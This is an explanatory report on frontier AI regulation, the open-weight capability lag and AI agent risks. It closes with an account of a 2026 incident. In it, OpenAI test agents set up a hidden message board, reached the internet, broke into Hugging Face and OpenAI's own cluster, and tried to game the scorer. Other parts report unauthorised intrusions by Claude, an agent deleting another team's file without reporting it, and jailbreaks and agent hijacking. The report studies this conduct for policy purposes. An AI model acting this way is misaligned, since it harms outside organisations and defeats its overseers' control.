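# Can AI rules keep up? Frontier AI governance, the spread of capabilities and the risks of AI agents

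## Frontier AI, AI agents and the rules that apply to them

Frontier AI governance is the mix of laws, technical standards, voluntary pledges and company policies that apply to the most capable general-purpose AI models and the products built on them. Nearly all of it dates from 2023 or later. Critics often say it is too slow, because a developer can release several models in the time a legislature needs to pass one statute, and competitors match those models' capabilities within months. In *Agile AI governance*, an article for the World Economic Forum, Banifatemi and Yee Amezaga argue that oversight built around periodic compliance cannot keep pace with systems that keep changing after release. They do not measure how fast either the oversight or the systems change, and Banifatemi works for Cognizant, a technology company whose monitoring platform is one of the article's examples. Still,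 the concern became harder to dismiss in 2026, when Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta, three of the largest AI developers, disclosed that models had got out of their test environments. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, counts four cases in which Anthropic's Claude models entered other organisations' systems without authorisation.

### Models, agents and safeguards

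A model is the trained core of an AI system. It consists of a very large set of numbers, called weights or parameters, that training adjusts until the output is useful. A frontier model is a general-purpose model at or near the highest capability reached so far, such as the newest large models in OpenAI's GPT, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini series. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Converging Risks* (2026), the leading models could write and debug software, analyse scientific material and help plan multi-step operations by May 2026, though their performance was uneven. Most of these abilities are dual-use. For example, a model that helps a security team find a flaw in its software can also help an attacker find it.

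Frontier AI is hard to define in law because the frontier keeps moving. GPT-4 was at the frontier in 2023 and is far behind it now. California and New York use a compute threshold, an amount of training computation above which a model legally counts as a frontier model. This legal definition can differ from the everyday meaning, because it still covers old models that better ones have overtaken and could exclude a very capable new model that was trained efficiently.

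An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal over many steps, using tools and acting on other systems with limited human supervision. A chatbot asked about a bug in a program suggests a fix, while a coding agent given the same bug opens the files, edits them, runs the tests, reads the error messages and tries again, perhaps for hours, with nobody approving each step. The agent is a model plus software that turns the model's output into actions, such as running a command, loading a web page or sending a message. One company can therefore use a model only to answer questions in a chat window, while another gives the same model the passwords to its servers. How much damage an agent can do depends on its access to other systems as well as on the model's ability.

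A closed model, such as Anthropic's Claude, runs only on computers that its developer controls or approves, and users reach it through an app or a programming interface. Anyone can download, run and modify the weights of an open-weight model, such as R1, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025. The difference matters to regulators mostly because it affects what a developer can do after a mistake. If Anthropic learns that criminals are using Claude, it can change the model or cut off their accounts, but DeepSeek cannot recall R1 from people who have already downloaded it.

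Safeguards are measures that limit harmful use or behaviour. If somebody asks a closed model how to make a nerve agent, its training may lead it to refuse. If it answers, a separate filter may block the text, monitoring may flag the account after several similar requests, and the developer may ban the user. Of these safeguards, downloaded weights include only the trained refusal, which a user with some skill can remove with further training. A responsible company that hosts an open-weight model can add filters and monitoring, but a malicious user running it at home has no reason to.

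Capability diffusion is the spread of an ability from the first model that has it to cheaper and more widely available models, and so to more users. In September 2024 OpenAI released the first of its "reasoning" models, which work through a problem at length before answering. R1, released about four months later, worked the same way, and its weights were free to download. The open-weight lag is the time an open-weight model takes to match a closed one. Diffusion benefits hospitals, small firms and security teams as well as attackers.

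### Why law tends to trail technology

Legal scholars worried about this mismatch well before ChatGPT. They called it the pacing problem, meaning that technology tends to change faster than the law that governs it. Around 2010, scholars of emerging technology described innovation as accelerating while legislatures were gridlocked, agencies were taking longer to issue regulations and courts needed years to decide a case. The result can be an old rule that still applies but fits badly, or no rule at all. A bad fit can be easier to fix, because legislators can amend the existing law. The EU recently amended its AI Act, for example, to ban AI systems that generate non-consensual intimate images, according to the European Commission's *AI Act* page. The ban takes effect in December 2026.

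Faster lawmaking may not solve the problem, because a legislature that moves very fast may regulate the wrong thing. David Collingridge, a British scholar of science and technology, explained the difficulty in his 1980 book *The Social Control of Technology*. He argued that while a technology is young, society could control it fairly easily but does not know enough about its harms to justify doing so. Once the harms are apparent, "control has become costly and slow" (quoted in Genus and Stirling, 2018, *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*). This is called the Collingridge dilemma. A later law-review article, *Social Control of Technological Risks*, explains that the harms are hard to know early because a young technology is still changing, and its effects show only after people have built it into products, deployed it widely and arranged other things around it.

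Collingridge thought control was still possible, and his remedies were mostly ways to keep decisions easy to correct. Genus and Stirling complain that writers cite his dilemma much more than they engage with the rest of his work. He wanted societies to keep several technical options open, prefer systems that tolerate error, manage entrenchment (the way other arrangements come to depend on a technology), and be wary of relying on a few very large units. For AI, this advice supports arguments both for and against publishing a model's weights. Publication is almost impossible to reverse, which counts against it. But relying on three or four closed providers also makes it harder for a society to change course, and open-weight models are the most obvious alternative.

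Frontier AI fits the dilemma imperfectly in another respect. Collingridge pictured a technology that has one early stage and then matures. AI developers release new models every few months, sometimes with abilities that nobody has seen in use, so the period of ignorance keeps returning. Meanwhile, the businesses that depend on AI become harder to reorganize, so regulators may well face both halves of the dilemma at once. The Federation of American Scientists suggests that they ask whether evidence about a risk will arrive before the risk is locked in, and whether anyone can make it arrive sooner.

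### The main instruments in December 2026

Much of the recent American legislation is best understood as an attempt to obtain that evidence. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* describes California's SB 53 as starting with structured transparency to build an evidence base for later regulation. The EU's AI Act instead sorts most AI systems into four levels of risk according to their use, and places separate duties on general-purpose models. China's rules concentrate on services that companies offer to the public.

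| Instrument | Who must comply | Main duty | Start date | Binding or voluntary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Companies that supply or use AI in the EU, including providers of general-purpose models | Avoid banned practices; document general-purpose models; assess and reduce risks from the most capable ones | First bans February 2025; general-purpose model duties August 2025 | Binding |
| EU Code of Practice for general-purpose AI | Model providers that sign it | Follow agreed methods on transparency, copyright and safety | Published July 2025 | Voluntary, but a recognised way to show compliance with the Act |
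| California SB 53 | Developers of frontier models, with more duties for large ones | Publish and follow a safety framework; report critical safety incidents | 1 January 2026 | Binding |
| New York RAISE Act | Developers of frontier models that operate in New York, with more duties for large ones | Publish and follow a safety framework; report critical safety incidents, on a shorter deadline than California's | 1 January 2027 | Binding |
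| Illinois SB 315 | Large frontier developers | Undergo annual independent audits | Start of 2027; audits from 2028 | Binding |
| White House Accord on Super Intelligence | Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX | Set up internal controls, an internal checking team, an outside auditor and board oversight | Signed 29 September 2026 | Voluntary |
| China's Interim Measures for generative AI services | Companies offering generative AI to the public in China | Control content; pass a security assessment and register algorithms if the service can sway public opinion | 15 August 2023 | Binding |
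| Companies' own safety frameworks | The company that writes the framework | Test models for dangerous capabilities and match safeguards to the results | From September 2023 | Voluntary in origin |

Of the three state laws, only California's was in force when the agent incidents of 2026 came to light. Its requirements took effect on 1 January 2026, according to Inside Global Tech's *California Governor Signs Landmark AI Safety Legislation* (2025). New York's take effect a year later, according to the legal briefing *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. Illinois goes further than either on inspection because it requires audits. The law firm Morrison Foerster, in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026), calls this requirement the first of its kind in a state law.

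The line between binding and voluntary rules is less sharp than the table's last column makes it look. Anthropic published the first company framework in 2023, and other developers followed. The California Legislature acknowledges in SB 53's opening findings, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), that the major developers already had such frameworks, but objects that not all of them report consistently or in enough detail. The statute therefore requires every large frontier developer to publish a framework and comply with it. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* likewise allows the state's attorney general to seek a penalty from a large developer that breaks its own framework.

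Under this arrangement, the statute can stay the same while the company rewrites the technical part whenever its models change. In California, the company must publish any material change and its reasons within 30 days. The weakness is that the company still chooses most of the content, so it can loosen a commitment as quickly as it can tighten one.

The White House accord is not backed by a statute. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, calls it a formal version of industry self-regulation; President Trump called it "morally binding". The accord mentions possible future laws but commits no one to them. In early December the six companies agreed to have an internal safety team and an outside auditor by 31 December 2026, and minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027. But Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor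 model safety’*, points out that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

### Timing, coverage and execution

People who call AI rules "too slow" may mean that a rule arrives late, that it doesn't cover the case in hand, or that it applies on paper but nobody is able to carry it out. These complaints need different evidence, so timing, coverage and execution need separate tests.

A rule is timely if its duties apply before the capability has spread beyond the people the rule can reach. Even a law that took years to pass can meet this test if it sets a general duty early enough. California's SB 53, for example, requires large developers to assess catastrophic risks from each new frontier model they deploy, so the Legislature need not pass a new act for every model. However, a general duty is vaguer and therefore harder to enforce. Some laws also provide for their own revision.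 Under SB 53, the California Department of Technology must advise the Legislature by 1 January 2027, and every year after that, on whether to update the definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer", which the department's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act* page sets out. The definitions stay the same until legislators act.

A rule applies only if its text covers the developer, the system and the event. As capabilities spread, a law aimed at the frontier leaves out models that catch up later. California's legislators acknowledge in the act's findings, as reproduced by AGORA, that models from smaller companies, or from behind the frontier, may one day pose catastrophic risks and need further legislation. Agents raise a separate problem, because an intrusion into someone else's computers may hurt nobody and cost little, while the state laws require incident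 reports only for much more serious events. The accord addresses such intrusions more directly. Mascellino reports that it tells companies to ensure that their models do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways.

Carrying out a rule depends on whether a person or office has the information, skill, money and legal power to do so. New York's act creates an office to do this within the state's Department of Financial Services and charges large developers for its running costs. Under the accord, each company hires its own auditor, and no public authority can penalise a company that does not.

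A rule can do well on one of these tests and badly on another. The six companies signed the accord within weeks of the latest disclosures, and its wording fits the agent incidents well, but no one can enforce it. New York's act provides for an office, a budget and penalties, but it was not yet in effect when those incidents happened.

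## How quickly capabilities spread

Whether a rule takes effect in time depends partly on how long a capability stays with the few companies that are easy to regulate. Most attempts to measure this compare closed models with open-weight ones, because developers can't control who uses a model once they publish its weights. Measurements from 2026 mostly put the best open-weight models two to seven months behind closed ones. Much of the variation comes from choices about what to test and what counts as catching up.

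### Calculating the lag

An open-weight model's lag is the number of days between its release and that of the first closed model that scored at least as well on the same test. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measures this lag with a general index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis. The Chinese developer Moonshot published the weights of its model Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November 2026, 64 days after the release of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, the first closed model to reach the same level.

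After that, the lag grows by one day each day until a better open-weight model comes out. On 3 December, Kimi K3.1 Pro still led the open-weight models with a score of 337, and its lag had reached 93 days. The best closed model, Claude Fable 5.2, had scored 368 by then. The 64-day figure measures how fast a developer caught up, but an average that includes the waiting time is a better measure of how far behind open-weight models are on an ordinary day.

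The lag also varies a lot between developers. By Raschka's count, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B was 71 days behind when it came out in 2024 and DeepSeek's R1 was 130 days behind. Amazon's Ergo, the leading American open-weight model in December 2026, was 175 days behind.

The choice of test matters at least as much. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government testing body, ran a range of benchmarks on GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026 (*Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2*, 2026). On 30 competition problems in high-school mathematics, GLM-5.2 scored 98.6% and Anthropic's much stronger Mythos Preview scored 99.5%. On PortBench, which tests whether a model can rewrite command-line programs in a different programming language, GLM-5.2 scored 41.7% and Mythos Preview scored 80.1%. The mathematics problems were too easy to separate the two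 models, so those scores alone would wrongly suggest that the open-weight model had caught up.

### General ability

A composite index reduces this problem by pooling many benchmarks. The research group Epoch AI maintains one called the Epoch Capabilities Index. In October 2025, it estimated that the lag had averaged 3.5 months since January 2023, with a 90% confidence interval of 1.1 to 5.3 months. The lag varied widely over that period. For a few weeks in the summer of 2024, for example, Llama 3.1 405B scored level with the best closed model on the index.

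In May 2026 Epoch AI repeated the exercise with a different method and estimated a gap of four months. For each day from 1 January to 28 May, its researchers took the best open-weight model available and found the last date on which the best closed model was not clearly better. To judge this, they resampled the benchmark results many times and recalculated the index each time. They counted the open-weight model as having plausibly caught up with an older closed model if it came out ahead in at least 5% of the recalculations.

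This rule is generous. When the researchers required the open-weight model's score to be strictly higher, the lag rose from four months to six. Six months seems the better summary for anyone who takes "matching" literally, and a rough cross-check supports it. The average difference in scores was 8 points, and according to Epoch AI the frontier has been gaining about 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024. At that rate, 8 points take about seven months.

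The move from three months to four is not evidence that open-weight models are falling behind, because the method changed and four months was well inside the earlier interval.

CAISI also found a gap of about six months, judging GLM-5.2 similar overall to OpenAI's GPT-5.2, from December 2025. CAISI combines its benchmark results using item response theory, a statistical method that exam boards also use. The method estimates the difficulty of every task and the ability of every model together, so models given slightly different sets of tests can be placed on one scale.

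### Hacking ability

For risks from AI agents, a general index may be less useful than a direct test of what a model can do to other people's computers. In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) published *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, which reports that these models lag the frontier by 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025.

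The estimate rests on two kinds of test. One is a set of 70 narrow tasks that each test a specific skill, such as finding a flaw in a program or breaking a piece of cryptography. The easiest tasks suit a technical person with little security experience, and the hardest eight usually require ten or more years in the field. Models had five attempts at each task. GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best closed models from four months earlier at all four levels of difficulty.

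The other test is closer to what an attacking agent would do. AISI's experts built simulated company networks, called cyber ranges, and the model had to get through one without human help. The range called "The Last Ones" has about 20 machines and a 32-step attack chain, which AISI estimates would take a human expert around 20 hours. Here GLM-5.2 got as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which is almost seven months older. It kept pace with the newer Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled. DeepSeek's V4-Pro did worse than a closed model that was seven months older and had not been at the cyber frontier even when it was new.

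AISI treats the ranges as weaker evidence because there are fewer of them, and it cannot tell whether a stalled model lacked hacking skill or lost track of a long plan. The simulated networks also had no active defenders. Still, it makes sense that the lag would be longer on long tasks, where one failed step can stop the whole attack.

Other testers got similar numbers. CAISI found that GLM-5.2's cyber ability matched that of Opus 4.6, a lag of about four months. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* used an Epoch AI index built only from cyber benchmarks and found that GLM-5.2's successor, GLM-5.3, which Z.ai released in August 2026, was 6 to 7 months behind the closed frontier.

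A single lag for "AI capability" can hide how far an open-weight model trails on a particular skill. Moonshot's Kimi K3 was only 95 days behind at launch on Raschka's general index, but it did much worse on ExploitBench, a test of turning known software flaws into working attacks. NIST, CAISI's parent agency, published results showing that Kimi K3 failed in all 41 samples to achieve the most serious outcome, the ability to run any code on the target. The most capable models achieved it in 20 of 41 on average.

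Moonshot's models then improved quickly. According to AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026), the newer Kimi model matched Anthropic's Mythos 5, from June 2026, on three new cyber ranges with stronger defences. The Kimi weights came out in November, about five months after Mythos 5. AISI concluded that the gap had stayed roughly the same since July.

| Measurement | What it tests | Open-weight model | Lag |
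|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | General index | Leading models, 2023 to 2025 | 3.5 months on average |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General index | Best available each day, January to May 2026 | 4 months; 6 under the stricter rule |
| CAISI, July 2026 | General and cyber benchmarks | GLM-5.2 | About 6 months general, 4 cyber |
| AISI, July 2026 | 70 narrow cyber tasks; simulated networks | GLM-5.2 | 4 months on tasks; almost 7 on networks |
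| Barry, October 2026 | Cyber index | GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months |
| Raschka, December 2026 | General index | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 64 days at release; 93 by 3 December |

### Why the true lag is probably longer

The shortest lags in the table come from general indexes that rely on public benchmarks. Because anyone can read a public benchmark's questions, developers can tune their models to them, deliberately or by accident. Epoch AI thinks open-weight developers do this more, and notes that their models tend to do worse on private tests. Across 17 benchmarks, open-weight models in 2026 were roughly 4 to 6 months behind on the public ones and 8 to 10 months behind on the private ones.

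Z.ai placed GLM-5.2's coding ability between that of Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8, based on standard benchmarks. But on a software benchmark that CAISI wrote, the model did significantly worse than the older Opus 4.6.

Private tests are also biased, though the bias seems smaller. To keep their questions secret, testers often run open-weight models through outside hosting companies, and a badly configured host can make a model look weaker than it is. AISI says its setup probably underestimated the open-weight models slightly because it was not tuned to them. So 8 to 10 months may be too long, but I would be surprised if these problems accounted for the whole difference.

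Counting unreleased models would make these lags longer. Every figure above starts from a closed model's release, but the developer has had the model for some time by then, and sometimes it never offers the model to the public. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview only to selected security teams when it announced the model in April 2026. In CAISI's July tests, Mythos Preview scored 57.2% on ExploitBench, while GPT-5.5, the best publicly available model in the comparison, scored 40.7%. Outsiders cannot tell how much longer the lag would be if it were counted from the day a company first had a capability. The extra time is useful mainly to a regulator whose rules apply before release. A hospital's security team gets little from it unless the developer shares the model or a warning.

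All these figures are also retrospective. They show the age of the closed models that today's open-weight models have matched, but legislators want to know when open-weight models will match today's closed ones. AISI warned in July that its results did not predict whether open-weight models would repeat the large jumps that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had just made.

### How a capability travels

A capability often spreads first to another closed developer. No model had completed "The Last Ones" before Mythos Preview, which did so in 3 of 10 runs. Within about a month, GPT-5.5 had completed it in 2 of 10, according to Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026). When a capability spreads this way, the companies that have it can still monitor users and close accounts.

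Open release removes that control in a single step. It also lets other developers study and build on the weights, which helps them make the next open-weight model. But a company must first train a model worth releasing, and people disagree about how Chinese developers do this so soon after American ones. Interconnects' *GLM-5.3* offers the simplest explanation, that Z.ai is very good at building models. Z.ai's researchers released their first GLM model in March 2021, well before ChatGPT.

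American officials place more emphasis on distillation, in which a developer sends a stronger model many questions or tasks, collects the answers, and trains its own model to produce similar ones. This can save a lot of work, because the weaker model learns from the answers how to solve problems that its developer would otherwise have to teach it in other ways.

On 8 September 2026 three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of "industrial-scale" distillation of American models, as The Next Web reported in *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*. Chinese officials had defended distillation as a standard technique in talks that July, according to Reuters' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (November 2026). The practice is indeed common and not in itself illegal, although OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms restrict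 using it to build competing models. The main dispute is over how much distillation has narrowed the gap between Chinese and American models. An unnamed US official told Reuters that Washington considers it the main reason, while two people familiar with the Chinese developers called it one factor among several.

Kimi K3 did well on ordinary benchmarks but failed on ExploitBench, which tests the ability to write attacks. Distillation from Claude could explain this pattern. The Decoder points out that Anthropic's filters block advanced hacking requests, so a training set made from Claude's answers would contain few examples of that skill. The explanation is plausible but far from conclusive, because a model whose developer had spent less effort on hacking would show the same pattern. If this explanation is right, a closed developer's filters slow the spread of a dangerous skill as well as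 stopping individual users.

Price affects how many people can use a capability once it is available. AISI estimated that, at advertised prices, a full-length run on its cyber ranges costs about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. V4-Pro did not get as far, so it is fairer to compare costs only on tasks that both it and Opus 4.5 solved every time. Those tasks cost $12.50 each with Opus 4.5 and $0.28 with V4-Pro. An attacker with a fixed budget could therefore make about 45 attempts with the open-weight V4-Pro for each attempt with the closed Opus 4.5.

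Even difficult attacks have become affordable. Software makers often publish security fixes before they reach users, and in the meantime an attacker can study a fix to find the flaw it repairs. In *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026) tested GLM-5.3 on fixes that Mozilla had published for Firefox but not yet shipped. The model built working attacks on six recent releases, for roughly $1,000 of computing each. A victim would only have had to load a web page.

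People can't necessarily run a model at home just because they can download it. CAISI ran GLM-5.2 on data-centre chips, which most people would have to rent. Smaller models that fit on a consumer graphics card take longer to catch up, but Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* includes a finding from August 2025 that they match frontier performance within a year or less. The spread to home computers matters for enforcement because a cloud company can notice and cut off a customer who rents its chips, but nobody is in a position to monitor a home computer.

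### Why cheaper training does not remove the lead

Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023) explain in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* why the leading companies can keep their advantage even as training gets cheaper. Better chips provide more computation per dollar, and better algorithms get more performance out of each computation, so training a model to any given level costs less. More developers can then afford that level, which the paper calls the access effect. The same gains also let every developer get more from its existing budget, which the paper calls the performance effect. This allows the biggest spenders to reach new capabilities first while older ones spread.

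A simple calculation shows how the two effects combine. Suppose that performance depends only on a developer's budget multiplied by current efficiency, and that efficiency triples every year. A model that costs $900 million to train now would cost $300 million next year and $100 million the year after, so a developer with a steady budget of $100 million would reach today's frontier in two years. But a developer that keeps spending $900 million would benefit from the same efficiency gains, so its smaller rival would still be two years behind. In general, the lag in years is the logarithm of the ratio between the budgets divided by the logarithm of the yearly efficiency gain, so it stays constant as long as that ratio and that gain do.

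The measured lags are much shorter than two years, so the best open-weight developers are evidently not just waiting for training to become cheap. In Epoch AI's data, for example, Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, from January 2026, scored slightly higher than xAI's Grok 4, from July 2025, with an estimated 86 times less training computation. The estimate for Grok 4 is speculative, and the model may have been unusually inefficient to train. GPT-5 beat both with an estimated 11 times as much computation as Kimi K2.5. Even so, a follower that knows what is possible, and perhaps learns from the leader's outputs, seems able to save far more computation than general efficiency gains would allow. This is a problem for the compute thresholds in California's and New York's laws.

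The model also helps to show where early rules are most useful. If the biggest spenders usually reach a dangerous capability first, they are best placed to test for it and warn others. But their continuing lead is only partly reassuring. A better AI model may help a defender against a hacker with last year's model, but only if the defender uses it. For some harms, there may be no good defence at any level of AI ability.

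### Safeguards spread less well

Open-weight models have not caught up on safeguards as they have on capabilities. SaferAI, a nonprofit that assesses AI risks, gave the open-weight model GLM-5.2 offensive hacking and dual-use biology tasks, and it refused none. Claude Opus 4.7 refused so consistently that SaferAI could not finish the hacking benchmark on it, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*.

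CAISI's results are more mixed. When its testers sent GLM-5.2 hacking requests with an openly malicious purpose, the model refused most of them, even when the testers used a publicly known jailbreak (a prompt designed to get around a model's training). But it refused none of the ten tasks that asked it to work as an agent and develop an attack on a software flaw. Z.ai had apparently trained the model to recognise openly malicious requests, which does little to stop an attacker who describes the task neutrally. On sensitive biology questions, GLM-5.2 answered less often than the other Chinese models in the comparison but much more often than the American ones.

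*GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that simple techniques got past the newer GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64% to 100% of simulated tests. The same techniques failed against Claude models with their safeguards on. The researchers work for Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai, so an outside replication would be useful. The tests also understate the problem, because the researchers did not first remove the model's trained refusals, as an attacker could.

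Some protections do remain when a model's weights are released. An attacker can hijack an agent that reads email by sending it a message with hidden instructions that it then obeys. None of the publicly available hijacking attacks that CAISI tried worked on GLM-5.2, although the American closed models better resisted attacks that CAISI's software tailored to each model. Developers plausibly have more reason to provide this protection than to make models refuse requests, because customers want an agent that strangers cannot take over, but few will pay for one that refuses their own requests.

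Safeguards on closed models can also be bypassed. Far.ai, a nonprofit, found hundreds of jailbreaks that each work on a wide range of requests to Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and xAI's Grok 4.5, according to The Next Web. Google and xAI can at least still fix their models.

### A lag behind a moving frontier

The practical effect of a lag of several months depends on how much the frontier improves in that time. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, measures this improvement with a "time horizon". It records how long skilled people take to complete a large set of tasks, mostly in software, and then gives the same tasks to AI agents. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured in human working time, that it completes with a 50% success rate. An agent with a two-hour horizon may need only minutes for a task that takes a person two hours.

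*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) puts the doubling time in METR's November update at about 3.6 months. Public models reached up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers, compared with about an hour for the best model in March 2025. The measured speed depends on the tasks. When METR (2026) revised its task set in January, the doubling time since 2024 fell from 109 days to 89.

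A 27-hour horizon does not mean that an agent can replace a person for 27 hours, because half the attempts at that length fail. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* adds that agents do substantially worse when people judge the work as a whole than when a program checks the result. Tasks that call for judgement are harder still. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff considered none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). These limits may apply less to breaking into computers, because the result is easy to check.

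If the open-weight lag on METR's tasks were four months, the best open-weight model would handle tasks a little under half as long as the best closed model could, and if it were seven months, about a quarter as long. A steady lag means that open-weight models improve as fast as the frontier does. AISI saw this in its December tests, when the gap had hardly changed since July but the best open-weight model had become better at hacking. At METR's current rate, if a legislature spent a year on a bill, open-weight models would handle tasks about ten times as long by the time it finished.

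## How AI agents cause harm, and what happened in 2026

An agent that can work on longer tasks can also do more damage before anybody checks on it. A chatbot's mistake usually hurts nobody until a person acts on it, but an agent can act on its own mistake by deleting a file, paying an invoice or logging in to a server.

### Why agents carry different risks

Small error rates matter more in long tasks. If an agent has an independent 1% chance of making a serious error at each step, its chance of making at least one over 100 steps is about 63%. The true figure is probably lower for ordinary errors, such as a broken line of code, because real agents often notice and fix them. But they can't undo some errors, such as sending a confidential file to a stranger.

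Agents often need deep access to a company's internal data to work well, according to ITPro's *Meta engineer trusted advice from an AI agent*. An agent given the password to a customer database so it can write a report can also leak the whole database, and anyone who hijacks the agent gets the same access. The line between agents and chatbots is not perfectly sharp, though, because an agent can also cause harm through a person who follows its advice. In the case ITPro describes, that person was a Meta engineer, who exposed user data.

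Agents also work faster than people can supervise them. A company could require a person to approve every command, but an agent can issue thousands in a weekend, most of them harmless. Reviewing them all would take much of the labour the agent was supposed to save, and a bored reviewer might well approve every command without checking it. The main alternative is software that flags unusual activity, which works only if its designers set it to look for the right things.

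When agents can exchange messages, one agent's discovery or mistake can spread to the rest. An agent may also treat another agent's message as an instruction, even though no person has approved it.

### Misuse, accidents and failures between agents

In deliberate misuse, a person uses an agent to cause harm. In November 2025, Anthropic reported that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used the company's coding agent, Claude Code, to try to break into about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions and government agencies. The group succeeded in a small number of cases. Anthropic estimated that the agent did 80% to 90% of the work, with people stepping in at a few decision points. The agent sometimes invented results or presented public information as secret, so the operators still had to check its output.

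*Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) compares a year of Anthropic's investigations of this kind with a standard catalogue of hacking techniques. The resulting patterns cast doubt on judging how dangerous attackers are by their technical sophistication or range of techniques. This doubt makes sense if an agent now supplies much of an attacker's skill.

An agent can also cause harm that nobody intended. In a test by the security company Gray Swan, an agent must free up space in storage that several teams share. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes a run in which the agent deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using, and finished without filing a report.

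In what developers call reward hacking, a model completes a task in a way that scores well but that the people who set it did not want. This comes partly from training by trial and error, in which the model receives a reward for a good result. If a shortcut produces the reward, training makes the model more likely to take similar shortcuts later.

Other failures arise between agents or organisations, even when each seems to be doing its own job. For example, a company may assume that its testing contractor has disconnected a machine from the internet, while the contractor assumes that the company wants it connected.

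These problems have different remedies. A developer can ban a criminal's account, but there is no account to ban when the developer's own agent breaks out of a test the developer is running. A single incident can also combine an agent's unintended actions with failures between agents and between companies, as happened in July 2026.

### The Hugging Face intrusion

In July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. The test was ExploitGym, a set of 898 problems built from real software flaws, each of which requires an agent to write a working attack, according to *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*. The agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which the public could already use, and a research model that OpenAI never meant to release. The research model did most of the attacking.

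The first signs appeared two months earlier, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). On 12 May, an agent in a training run left a note on an internal system asking other agents for a missing file. Agents then turned the system into an unofficial message board, although OpenAI had not enabled communication between many of them. On 26 May, an agent reached the internet, which OpenAI had not intended. An internal team noticed signs of both problems in late May, but OpenAI acknowledges that the leaders who handled the next stage did not know about the message board.

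On 4 July, the agents' heavy activity caused an outage. OpenAI's security team opened an incident the next day, tightened access and rebuilt the affected system, which wiped the message board. OpenAI then resumed the tests. By 8 July the agents had set up a new message board and were back on the internet.

They entered Hugging Face's systems on Saturday 11 July and extended their access over the weekend. Hugging Face shut them out on 13 July. Over the following days, agents turned back to OpenAI's network and gained administrator access to one of its research clusters.

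Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July. According to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the company had detected it with its own AI-assisted monitoring and reported it to law enforcement, but did not know which model was behind it. OpenAI did not yet know that its own agents were responsible. According to Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as an ordinary customer on 17 July to find out whether the breach had affected OpenAI's data. On 19 July, an alert about unusual activity on its own systems led OpenAI to investigate and start shutting down the tests. It connected the activity to Hugging Face on 20 July and publicly accepted responsibility the next day.

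That day, OpenAI (2026) said its security team had discovered the activity internally. This is accurate but easy to misread, because OpenAI's alert came eight days after the intrusion began and three days after Hugging Face had announced it.

#### Scale

OpenAI asked METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety research organisation, to study the agents' behaviour, though it limited what they could examine. The two organisations found that about 1,200 agents had sent some 70,000 messages on the message board, and that about 700 agents had taken part in the attack. Hugging Face reconstructed more than 17,000 recorded events. The agents ran code on dozens of its servers and obtained some private data and credentials, but the company found no tampering with the public models and datasets its users download. According to *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*, Bloomberg reported that the agents did in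 hours work that would take a skilled person weeks.

Hugging Face's investigators first tried to analyse the attack with closed frontier models, but the models' safeguards blocked the requests because the logs contained real attack commands. The investigators then ran Z.ai's open-weight GLM-5.2 on their own computers and finished the analysis in hours rather than the usual days. GLM-5.2's weak safeguards, which worried SaferAI, helped the investigators in this case.

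#### Why the agents did it

METR and Redwood read the agents' written reasoning and concluded that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automatic scorer worked, so that they could trick it. In July, OpenAI had believed the agents were looking for the answers to the test. But METR and Redwood told Forlini that the agents could already produce an answer to any problem within hours of finding one another on the message board, and that they spent most of their later effort making those answers look legitimate.

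They had read online that ExploitGym also checks how an agent obtained its answer. OpenAI's version of the scorer did not check this, so the intrusion did not improve their scores.

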